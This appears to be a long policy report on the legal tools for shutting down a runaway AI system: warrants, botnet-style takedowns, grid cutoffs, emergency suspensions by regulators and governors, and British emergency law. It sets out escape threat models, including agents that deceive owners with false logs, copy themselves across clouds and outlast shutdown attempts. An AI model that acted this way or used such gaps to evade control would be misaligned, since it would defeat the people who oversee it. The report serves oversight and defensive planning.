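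In case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent on rented US servers, the cloud company can disconnect the machines without an order once it knows which ones they are. Section 706 would matter only if the agent had spread across several clouds and nobody could find all of it. Closing the exchanges between those clouds might slow its copying, but it would also cut off hospitals, banks and many of the people hunting for the agent. An arrangement like Standard Operating Procedure 303, with verified contacts at each cloud company, would probably help more.

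Section 706 is nearly useless in case 3, the foreign model whose weights anyone can download, because people who already have the weights can run the model offline. During a war the president could cut Americans off from copies hosted abroad by closing the stations where undersea cables come ashore, but this would also cut off all other traffic on those cables. Some other governments can order carriers to block a single service, which does far less damage. A US department that had taken control of a carrier might be able to do the same.

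## Court orders, seizures and cutting the electricity

Federal prosecutors can have a computer switched off if a judge approves, even without a war, a foreign customer or a declared emergency. They have used this power against criminal software since at least 2011, so it has a record of stopping programs that the machines' owners could not stop themselves, and that record is much longer than those of the other powers. It also meets the condition Justice Jackson set in the steel case, because someone outside the executive branch has to agree first. But prosecutors usually need evidence of a crime, and there may be none even if an AI system is dangerous.

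### What a judge can authorize

A seizure warrant is the simplest tool. Without telling the owner, prosecutors show a magistrate judge probable cause that someone used the property to commit a crime. Federal hacking law makes equipment used for hacking subject to forfeiture, so a warrant can cover a server or a domain name. It can also cover a rented account. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department had seized a cloud computing account that hosted back-end systems for subsidiaries of the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The department alleges that the subsidiaries helped people move the proceeds of cryptocurrency fraud.

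Seizing the hardware is cruder. In April 2009, FBI agents with a warrant removed servers from a Dallas data center, and nearly 50 businesses unconnected to the investigation lost their email and data.

Prosecutors can also sue under two federal statutes for an injunction against continuing fraud (18 U.S.C. 1345) or continuing illegal interception of communications (18 U.S.C. 2521). A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days with one extension, but must hold a hearing before granting anything longer. An AI agent that steals passwords or tricks people into paying it would fit these statutes. One that only does damage might not, because the fraud statute does not list ordinary hacking. Private companies can also sue, so a victim of an AI agent would not have to wait for the government. Microsoft has won similar orders against botnet operators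 since 2010.

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure covers warrants, and since December 2016 it has let one magistrate judge authorize remote access to computers in other parts of the country. The judge can do so when someone has used technology to hide the computers' location, or when a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Prosecutors treat deleting malware as a seizure, and magistrate judges have accepted that.

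The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other decisions. It matters here because a cloud company hosting an AI system is usually a bystander to the case. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded dialed numbers, since the help was necessary and cost the company little. The limits are less clear when the help is more demanding. In 2016 a California magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone. Ordering a cloud company to switch off a rented server is much closer to the telephone case.

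Police can act without a warrant when delay would put lives at risk, as they do when they enter a burning house. Officers who knew which machine was attacking a hospital could probably enter the data center, turn it off, and justify the decision to a court afterwards.

### Three takedowns

Most of the experience with these tools comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely.

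The Coreflood botnet stole banking passwords. On April 11, 2011, federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unknown defendants and obtained authority to seize 29 domain names, according to Krebs on Security, a cybersecurity news site. Schwartz (2011) reported in *FBI Busts Coreflood Botnet* that they also had warrants for five control servers in five states. On April 12, a judge issued a restraining order that let the FBI replace those servers with its own. When an infected computer requested instructions, the FBI's server sent it a command to stop running Coreflood.

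The Department of Justice said Coreflood had infected more than two million computers. The program started again whenever a computer rebooted, so the FBI's server had to keep repeating the stop command. Later that month the court replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that by June the FBI had removed the program from about 19,000 machines. The court took one day to act, but Coreflood had already infected some 378,000 computers by 2008.

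Fox 13 News' *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies* mentions botnet disruptions in 2023 and 2024 and the removal of malware from thousands of American computers in 2025. One disruption targeted Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that hid its attacks on American infrastructure by routing them through other people's routers. In December 2023, a federal court in Texas authorized the FBI to delete the group's malware from hundreds of privately owned US routers and block them from reconnecting to the botnet. The Justice Department announced the operation on January 31, 2024. The block was temporary because restarting a router removed it. In a separate operation against a botnet run by Russian military intelligence, the department said owners could reverse the FBI's changes with a factory reset.

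The 2025 removal targeted PlugX, malware that Chinese hackers had used to steal files. French police and a French security company had gained control of a server that could send commands to PlugX, which had a built-in self-delete command. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and sent the command to about 4,258 American computers and networks before the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025. It first tested that the command did no other damage, but officials may not have time for such testing with an AI agent.

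### How an AI agent differs from a botnet

Criminal law generally requires a person who intended the crime. Coreflood's operators were unknown, but they had plainly set out to steal. If an AI agent breaks into networks against its owner's wishes, there may be no guilty person. This might not matter in the first hours, because probable cause is a low standard and investigators could reasonably suspect a human hacker. The legal basis weakens once they learn that no human was involved. A judge might still hold that the servers are subject to seizure, or that an owner who keeps the agent running after a warning becomes responsible, but no court seems to have decided either point.

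Botnets also tend to depend on a few fixed addresses. In August 2026 the FBI disabled QScan and QTRouter, two Chinese-linked hacking tools, by seizing web domains. Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network* quotes the Justice Department as saying the domains were "hard-coded" into both programs, which needed them to communicate and authenticate. A provider can similarly cut off an AI agent that sends its requests to a hosted model, but not one running its own copy of the weights, which may be able to rent a new server when it loses the old one. Such an agent is also unlikely to have a built-in self-delete command that investigators can trust.

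Coreflood could run on any office PC, but an agent that relies on a powerful model needs expensive chips, which far fewer places have. This helps investigators only while capable models stay large.

According to Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, and were loose on the internet for four days. A judge can sign an order in an afternoon, but to stop these models with one, prosecutors would have needed to discover them, work out whose they were and locate their servers within those four days.

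No court-ordered takedown of an AI agent seems to have been made public by early December 2026. The year's known operations had conventional targets. In March, US, Canadian and German authorities moved against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that American investigators seized virtual private servers as well as domains. In April, the Department of Justice announced that the FBI had sent commands to hijacked American routers to collect evidence and reset their settings.

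### The Brown University ladder

In October 2026 Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, asked whether officials could stop a runaway system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They place a power cut at the top of a ladder of six responses, each with its own way of failing:

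1. The developer or the business using the system monitors it. This fails if the system hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects it voluntarily and revokes its credentials. This fails if the agent has accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines the developer does not control.
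4. The data center operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order to overcome this takes time.
5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the facility. They have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection is a problem. The legal powers, which include Section 706, are ill-suited or untested.
6. The utility or government cuts off grid power. This fails if backup power keeps the facility running or the agent has computers abroad.

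The paper warns that the failures may not be independent. A capable agent could deceive its owner with false monitoring data, or persuade the people who would otherwise order a shutdown that nothing is wrong.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a moderate emergency. In one that threatened civilization, they think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Their example of a moderate emergency is an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial hacking work and runs in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs throughout. The developer licensed the underlying model to the firm and has no control over the agent.

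If the companies involved do not act voluntarily in such a case, the paper proposes going to court and describes a power cut as at best "a weak backstop." It identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent's machines, on-site backup power, and uncertainty over who has the legal authority and which institution would carry out the order. Finding the machines may be the hardest part. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a runaway agent are smaller and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

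Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) raises the main worry about going through the courts, that an agent could copy itself elsewhere before its power is cut. If the agent has already gone unnoticed for several weeks, another day spent getting an order may change little. But if it can move in minutes, no legal procedure is fast enough, and the paper accepts that cutting the power would then probably fail.

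### Whether electricity law allows a cutoff

#### Federal emergency powers

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the best-known emergency power over the grid. After finding an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity "or other causes," the secretary of energy can issue orders without involving the president, giving notice or holding a hearing. The section authorizes orders to connect facilities and to generate, deliver or transmit power, but it does not mention disconnecting a customer.

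The government has recently used the section broadly. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used a power designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department also used it to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers. Both uses were meant to keep electricity flowing. Officials could try ordering a utility to deliver a data center's share of power to someone else, but if there was no shortage, a court would probably recognize the order as a pretext.

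Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is a better fit and seems to be a narrow exception to the Brown finding. The president must declare in writing that a "grid security emergency" exists. One kind of emergency is a malicious electronic act that threatens the devices and networks on which the grid's reliability depends. The secretary may then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore the grid. The orders can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. They can last up to 15 days and can be renewed.

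If an agent in a Virginia data center were attacking power stations, the secretary could arguably order the data center disconnected the same day, because it uses the grid and cutting it off would protect the grid. The section would not help if the agent were attacking hospitals or banks, and it does not cover the local distribution lines that supply many smaller sites. A developer's lawyers would also argue that software cannot be malicious, though the government might answer that an attack is malicious whoever or whatever carries it out.

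#### State and local powers

State regulators decide when a utility may cut off a customer. Rules commonly let the utility disconnect without notice if there is a dangerous condition on the premises, such as faulty wiring. A data center running a rogue agent would be drawing power normally, so a utility that disconnected it under such a rule would be taking a large legal risk. State regulators have more influence before a data center is built. PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes their growing role in deciding where data centers go, and regulators might be able to make an emergency cutoff a condition of new connections.

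Cities that own their utilities may have more freedom to cut off a customer's power. In August 2020 the mayor of Los Angeles had the city's utility cut power to a house in the Hollywood Hills whose residents kept holding parties in breach of pandemic rules. The reason was danger to people elsewhere, not faulty wiring, and the same would be true of an AI system. This is a small precedent, and a data center owner would contest a shutoff much harder than the residents did. But Santa Clara, California, which has dozens of data centers, also owns its electric utility.

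Texas has come closest to a general power to disconnect data centers. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires customers that use 75 megawatts or more and connect after December 31, 2025 to have arrangements that let the grid operator cut their load in an emergency. Journalists called this a kill switch, and the equipment would work as one, but the operator can use it only when electricity is so short that it is already ordering blackouts. The law also lets the operator ask large users to switch to their own generators at an earlier stage, which leaves the computers running.

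Other proposed rules for data centers concern grid reliability rather than AI safety. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* that in October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more of the burden during power shortages. The following month, NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, sent regulators separate proposals for large computing customers, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM had been considering standards that would require data centers to stay connected through disturbances, because sudden disconnections threaten the grid.

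### Backup power

The event behind PJM's concern also shows why cutting grid power may not stop an AI system. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) put the lost load at 3.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, and PJM called it the largest such event in its history. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) compares it with a similar event in 2024. Colgan and colleagues point out that backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

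If the electricity is cut, a site with full backup switches to several other sources in turn. At sites with the newest equipment, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, storage inside the servers responds within milliseconds, battery-backed supplies in less than a second, and larger batteries in a few seconds, followed by generators. Diesel generators often have a day or two of fuel on site, and the operator can order more. An AI agent would have that long to move elsewhere, and it could infer from the switch to backup power that someone was trying to stop it.

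Cutting power at the substation could still work at some sites. Microsoft has said that it built its Fairwater AI data center in Atlanta without backup generators or battery supplies for the AI chips, because the local grid is reliable. Other companies plan to generate their own power, and a utility cannot disconnect a site it does not supply. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects, totaling 10.6 gigawatts, that would rely mainly on their own power. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas.

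Prosecutors could ask a judge to order a data center's generators shut off, but the government may not want that. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on behalf of Elon Musk's company xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of its data centers. The Defense Department called that data center critical to national security (DiGangi 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

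An order to the data center's operator avoids the problem of backup power. Staff can turn off a single rack, and many computer rooms have an emergency button, meant for firefighters, that cuts both the grid supply and the batteries. The utility doesn't need to cut the power if the operator cooperates or a court compels it to. An operator that resists may be able to keep the system running on backup power for a day or more after the grid supply is cut.

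### The three test cases in court

In case 1, where the developer of a hosted US model disputes the danger, this route is weak. Officials who think the model helps hackers too much could not show a judge that the developer committed a crime. They could argue that the model is property that criminals have used, but the same argument would let them seize a search engine. A warrant for particular hackers' accounts would be much easier to obtain and would leave the model available to everyone else. If prosecutors sued for an injunction instead, a judge would want to hear both sides' experts before taking a major product off the market, and the model would probably stay online in the meantime. Electricity law would not help, because the model does not threaten the grid.

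Court orders are most useful in Case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent on rented US servers. The firm can consent to having its account searched and closed, so the first step is to phone the cloud company. The company would need to check that the caller really represents the firm, because the agent has the firm's passwords and might make a convincing call itself. Once satisfied, the company could stop the machines under its ordinary contract terms. The whole process might take an hour or two.

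The cloud company might hesitate, perhaps because the machines also run software for the firm's customers. Prosecutors could then apply for a seizure warrant by telephone. The warrant has to describe what agents may seize, and the firm's billing records should identify the account. To avoid a repeat of the Dallas raid, the FBI would have the cloud company stop the firm's virtual machines and leave the shared hardware alone. The cloud company should copy the disks first, because investigators will need the copy to learn what the agent did and whether it opened other accounts.

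If the agent has rented servers from a second company under a false name, the first warrant does not cover them. Investigators would have to trace payments and network connections, demand records from each provider, and go back to the judge for every new account they find. Stopping the machines one at a time would also alert the copies still running, so it would be better to find as many as possible and stop them together. But that leaves a dangerous agent running for longer, which is a hard choice if it is attacking hospitals.

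A restraining order could speed this up. As in Coreflood, prosecutors could sue unknown defendants, and the judge could use the All Writs Act to direct several cloud companies to look for the agent and shut it down. The companies would have a court order to point to if a customer complained. But they could search only for signs investigators already knew, such as a particular file of weights or a payment account, and a capable agent might change those.

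If nobody could tell where a copy was running, a judge could use Rule 41 to let the FBI log in with the agent's own credentials and stop it. But the rule does not clearly authorize searches abroad, and the FBI would need Germany's help if a copy reached a German server. The March botnet operation shows that countries can cooperate in this way when they have time to plan.

The electricity powers add little in case 2. Cutting power to a cloud data center would leave the agent running if the backup power worked, and would interrupt thousands of other customers if it failed. The exception would be an agent attacking the grid from a site whose operator refused to act. Section 215A might then justify disconnecting the site before a local judge had ordered it.

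The PlugX operation, in which the FBI deleted a malware file from thousands of computers, is a weak precedent for case 3, the foreign model whose weights anyone can download. The owners of those computers did not know they had the malware and had no reason to want it. People who downloaded a model did so on purpose, and possessing it is not a crime. Prosecutors could seize a copy that someone had used for hacking, one defendant at a time, but they could not seize everyone else's copies unless Congress made possession illegal.

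## Immediate suspensions by US safety regulators and state governors

Some safety regulators can stop a product without a judge's approval, which prosecutors need to switch off someone else's computer. Usually they can do this because the law requires a permit to sell or operate the product, and they can suspend the permit. Some can also act first and hold the hearing afterwards if they find an "imminent hazard", meaning a danger too urgent for the usual notice period. California has used powers like these twice against AI systems that drive cars.

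### Agencies that must go to court or hold a hearing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has no similar power to order an AI company to stop immediately. It can act against unfair or deceptive conduct in most industries, but if it issues its own complaint, it must give the company at least 30 days before the hearing, and an order to stop normally takes effect 60 days after the company receives it.

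The FTC can also ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. A judge may grant one within a day against a fraudster who is about to hide the money. A well-known developer would get a hearing, and the FTC would have to show that it was likely to win. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This is hard to show for a model that helps a few hackers but also helps millions of other people.

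The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how slow FTC action can be. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and in December 2023 the company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security. Rite Aid had already stopped using it in 2020.

Some laws that address imminent hazards still require the agency to go to court. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, must sue in federal court before it can have an imminently hazardous product seized.

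### Cruise in 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The officials learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. Cruise said publicly that it had shared the material promptly. A year later it admitted submitting a false report about the crash to the federal auto-safety regulator and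 agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A deputy director signed the order, and neither the governor nor a judge had to approve it. Police could impound any car that Cruise kept running commercially.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless-testing permit the same day. The car in the crash was not operating under that permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might react just as badly. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

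Cruise had five days to request a hearing. The DMV would have had to hold it within 21 days of the request, and the suspension would have stayed in force until then. Cruise did not appeal. Within days it stopped its driverless cars across the United States, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The order took effect the day the DMV issued it, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after officials received the full video. Most of the delay came from finding out what had happened, because officials depended on the company they were investigating for information. Officials worried about an AI model would often be in the same position, because the developer holds the usage logs and most of the test results.

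### Waymo in 2026

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that let it limit where, when and in what weather a company's driverless cars operate, and how many it runs. Its *Order to Adopt* normally requires 30 days' written notice before the department restricts a permit, but the department can skip the notice if it finds an imminent hazard.

It made that finding against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, in November, after three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction took effect on November 11 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It applied to Waymo's driverless permits for both testing and carrying the public, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported.

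KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) dated both incidents to the week of the order, so the DMV acted within a few days. It could move faster than it had against Cruise partly because it already had a record of the problem. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after Waymo cars drove into construction zones on May 18, and in June Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars for a software update. The DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on the cars' continued driving into construction zones.

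Waymo said there was no collision on Highway 101 and nobody was hurt, but the DMV did not have to prove that anyone had been hurt or that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers. A developer that disputes the danger of its product has far fewer arguments available under a rule like this than in an FTC lawsuit.

Like Cruise, Waymo had a right to a hearing, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, would conduct the hearing, so Waymo would have to go to court for an independent decision. Waymo instead said it was working with officials to resume freeway rides (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also took its cars off freeways in other states, which the DMV could not have ordered.

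The DMV set no end date for the freeway suspension, and Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem. TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo must submit its next fix for review before its cars can return to freeways. The cars could keep driving on city streets. The suspension is much more precise than the June order to Anthropic.

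The 2026 rules also contain a much faster power. A local emergency official can send a driverless-car company an electronic message marking off an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This works because the rules require companies to set up a channel for these messages in advance. Federal officials had no comparable channel to Anthropic in June.

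Federal law could still limit California's rules. Covington lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech note that some of the design requirements may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design, and that federal and state politicians have promised to overturn or negate the rules. The power to suspend a permit is probably safer from federal challenge, because states have traditionally decided who may drive on their roads.

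### Why a general-purpose model mostly escapes

The DMV could stop Cruise and Waymo quickly because neither company could lawfully run driverless cars without the agency's permission. Releasing a chatbot requires no permit, so Congress or a state legislature would have to create a licensing system before officials could halt a chatbot this way.

A regulator can still stop a particular use of a general-purpose model if that use needs approval. Different agencies could stop a hospital from using a model to read X-rays and an airline from using it to help fly planes. But no permit covers a criminal's use of the same model to write malware, the use that worried officials in June.

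#### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews much of the software that diagnoses or treats patients, and has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI. If the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the maker and distributors to immediately stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The FDA must offer a hearing within 10 days of issuing the order.

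Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A model sold as a tool for reading X-rays is a device, but a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain usually is not. The FDA could order the X-ray product withdrawn, but the developer could keep offering the underlying model for other uses.

#### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, including their software, and can issue emergency orders without notice. On March 13, 2019, it grounded Boeing's 737 Max, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators found that flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in both crashes. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020. The grounding is a strong precedent for stopping a product because of its software, though regulators in China and Europe acted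 first.

A company whose certificate the FAA suspends in an emergency can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The company has 48 hours to ask, and the board must decide within five days. A similar system for AI models would give developers a quick independent review without a judge, but it would depend on a certificate that AI developers do not need today.

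### What a governor could order

A state governor's emergency powers do not depend on a permit. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when there is a disaster or "extreme peril" to people or property that is, or is likely to become, too much for any single city or county to handle. The Act's examples include fires, epidemics and cyberterrorism, and it also covers "other conditions", so an AI agent attacking hospitals across the state would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that might help hackers in the future would.

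The governor's written emergency orders take effect as soon as they are issued. They last until the governor or the legislature ends the emergency, and anyone who willfully disobeys risks up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

#### Ordering a company to stop

A governor's most direct route to halting an AI system is the state's police power, its general authority to protect health and safety, which the governor can exercise during an emergency. On March 19, 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom used emergency powers to order Californians to stay at home except for essential needs and work, which closed many businesses almost immediately. In 2021 a state appeals court held that the California Emergency Services Act lets a governor make new rules in an emergency as well as enforce existing ones. An order telling a data center in Santa Clara to stop running a specific AI model could rest on the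 same authority.

#### Taking over a data center

The Act also lets the governor commandeer private property or personnel considered necessary to deal with the emergency. This seems broad enough to cover a data center and the engineers who run it. The governor could have the engineers switch off a few racks without affecting other customers.

The state must pay the reasonable value of what it takes, so the governor would have good reason to take only the machines involved and return them quickly. The Act also bars the governor from commandeering newspapers, news wire services, or radio and television stations. A developer might argue that a chatbot deserves similar protection, but the list includes nothing like one.

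#### Suspending laws

The governor can suspend state regulatory statutes and agency rules that would delay the response. This would not stop an AI company by itself, because suspending a law only removes a duty. But it might help with cutting the electricity, because the governor could suspend the state rules on disconnecting customers and order the utility to cut off the site. The site could still run on any backup power it has.

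Other governors may have less power than California's. Frazier (2024), in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, writes that governors in many states lost some of the legal and social basis for sweeping action during the coronavirus pandemic, while many legislatures gained authority. He also points to provisions in 35 state constitutions, based on a Cold War template, meant to keep government running after a catastrophe. Courts have said little about what would trigger these provisions or what powers they give legislatures.

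### Limits from federal law and interstate commerce

An order from California's governor to a data center in the state would do little if the developer could move the model to servers in Oregon. Ordering the developer itself to stop would be more effective. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, where a state court could enforce the order against them. But that order would also cut off customers in Texas who use servers in Virginia.

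The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long held that this also limits how states can regulate it. A state generally cannot discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefit justifies. An order that treated every dangerous model alike, wherever its developer was based, would probably pass the discrimination test. The burden would be harder to defend if the state shut down a service that millions of people in other states relied on.

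The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* would help the governor defend an order. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and refused to strike down state laws merely because they have large effects elsewhere. But the ban covered only pork sold in California. An order modeled closely on it would forbid a developer to serve Californians, which is weaker than stopping the model. A court would probably allow a wider order against an agent already attacking California hospitals, because stopping it only for local users would not protect the hospitals.

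A federal statute overrides any state order that conflicts with it. For example, if the Commerce Department had used the DPA to reserve a data center's chips for the Pentagon, the governor could not lawfully take them. A state also cannot shut down the federal government's own systems. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but the order alone cannot cancel a state's emergency powers. California's 2026 plans for a dedicated AI shutdown power suggest that state officials don't think their existing powers are enough.

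### The three test cases

In case 1, the hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger, there is no permit for a regulator to suspend, and the FTC would have to persuade a judge to order a halt while the model stayed online. The governor of California could act the same day if the developer were based there, but a court might well suspend the order if the only evidence of "extreme peril" were a disputed test result. In case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent on rented US servers, a governor's order would be more useful because the danger is clear and the cloud company would probably welcome the order. It would work only until the agent reached a server in another state, whose governor would then have to act. In case 3, the foreign model whose weights anyone can download, a governor could stop data centers in one state from hosting the model, and the FTC could sue American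 companies that offered it unfairly or deceptively, but neither could do much about copies on people's own machines. If any of these systems were built into a medical device, an aircraft or a driverless car, the regulator could stop that product within a day, but the model would keep running everywhere else.

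## Emergency and infrastructure laws in Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan

A national government can apply an emergency order across a whole country, while a California governor's order is hard to enforce outside the state. Britain and Canada have general emergency statutes that allow a wide range of orders once ministers can show that serious harm is happening or imminent. A newer kind of law lets ministers give orders to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power stations, water systems and data centers. Australia and Japan go further and let officials work on a company's computers directly when the company can't or won't act. The FBI similarly works on private computers to delete malware, but it needs a judge's warrant.

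### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's general emergency law is Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare must include at least one listed harm, such as deaths, injuries, damage to property, or disruption of health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI agent shutting down hospitals would meet this definition even if no human intended it. A model that might one day help hackers fits less easily, although the Act also covers emergencies that are about to occur.

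Ministers can make emergency regulations without first declaring an emergency. They usually do so through an Order in Council, which the monarch formally approves. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make the regulations alone. An emergency must be happening or imminent, and there must be an urgent need for new rules to prevent, control or mitigate it. According to *Part 2 Emergency powers*, ministers must also declare at the front of the regulations that the measures are appropriate, proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights.

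With a few exceptions, the regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament can. They can forbid specified activities and allow officials to requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation. A minister could therefore forbid a data center to run a named model, or have officials take over the building. The maximum penalty for disobeying is three months in prison or a fine, which might do little to deter a large company.

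The regulations take effect before Parliament votes, but they lapse seven days after ministers present them unless both Houses approve them. Approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down regulations that breach human rights.

No government has ever used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In March 2020 ministers relied on public-health law for the coronavirus lockdown and got a new statute through Parliament in less than a week. They might have less time than that to respond to a dangerous AI system, which would make the Act more attractive, but the first minister to use it would have no precedent to cite if a company sued.

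### Orders to British carriers and investors

Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets the secretary of state make Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend or restrict a company's right to run a network or provide a communications service. The secretary of state needs reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to protect public safety or public health, or in the interests of national security, but there does not have to be an emergency. Ofcom hears the company's objections as soon as practicable after issuing the order. A company that breaches the order commits a crime.

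The Act would be hard to use against a chatbot's operator, because it defines a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals, and a chatbot produces answers rather than carrying other people's messages. An order to the carriers that connect a data center to the internet would be more likely to work. It would also be much easier to justify than an order under Section 706, the US wartime power, because the British power does not require a threat of war. But a large data center buys connections from several carriers, so the minister would have to act against all of them.

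The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers freeze a deal while they investigate, then block it, undo it or attach conditions. AI is one of 17 sectors in which many buyers must notify the government before completing a deal. The Act is of limited use for halting an AI system because ministers can act only when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, for example by buying more than 25% of the shares or acquiring the right to use a piece of software. In July 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Beijing company, so it could probably stop a developer from licensing its model weights abroad.

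The Act gives ministers no power over a developer that runs its own model, however dangerous the model is, because the developer has not transferred control to anyone. In case 2, an agent has taken control of a small firm's accounts in the everyday sense by locking the firm out, but the Act refers to a person gaining control, and software is not a person.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

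The British government introduced a bill in November 2025 to fill part of this gap, but the bill had not become law by early December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on December 7.

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) brings data centers under Britain's existing cybersecurity rules as an essential service. As introduced, it covers sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. A commercial site just below the 1-megawatt limit could still power several hundred advanced AI chips, enough to run many copies of a capable agent. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*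 (2026) includes Baroness Kidron's proposal to let Ofcom include smaller data centers if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life.

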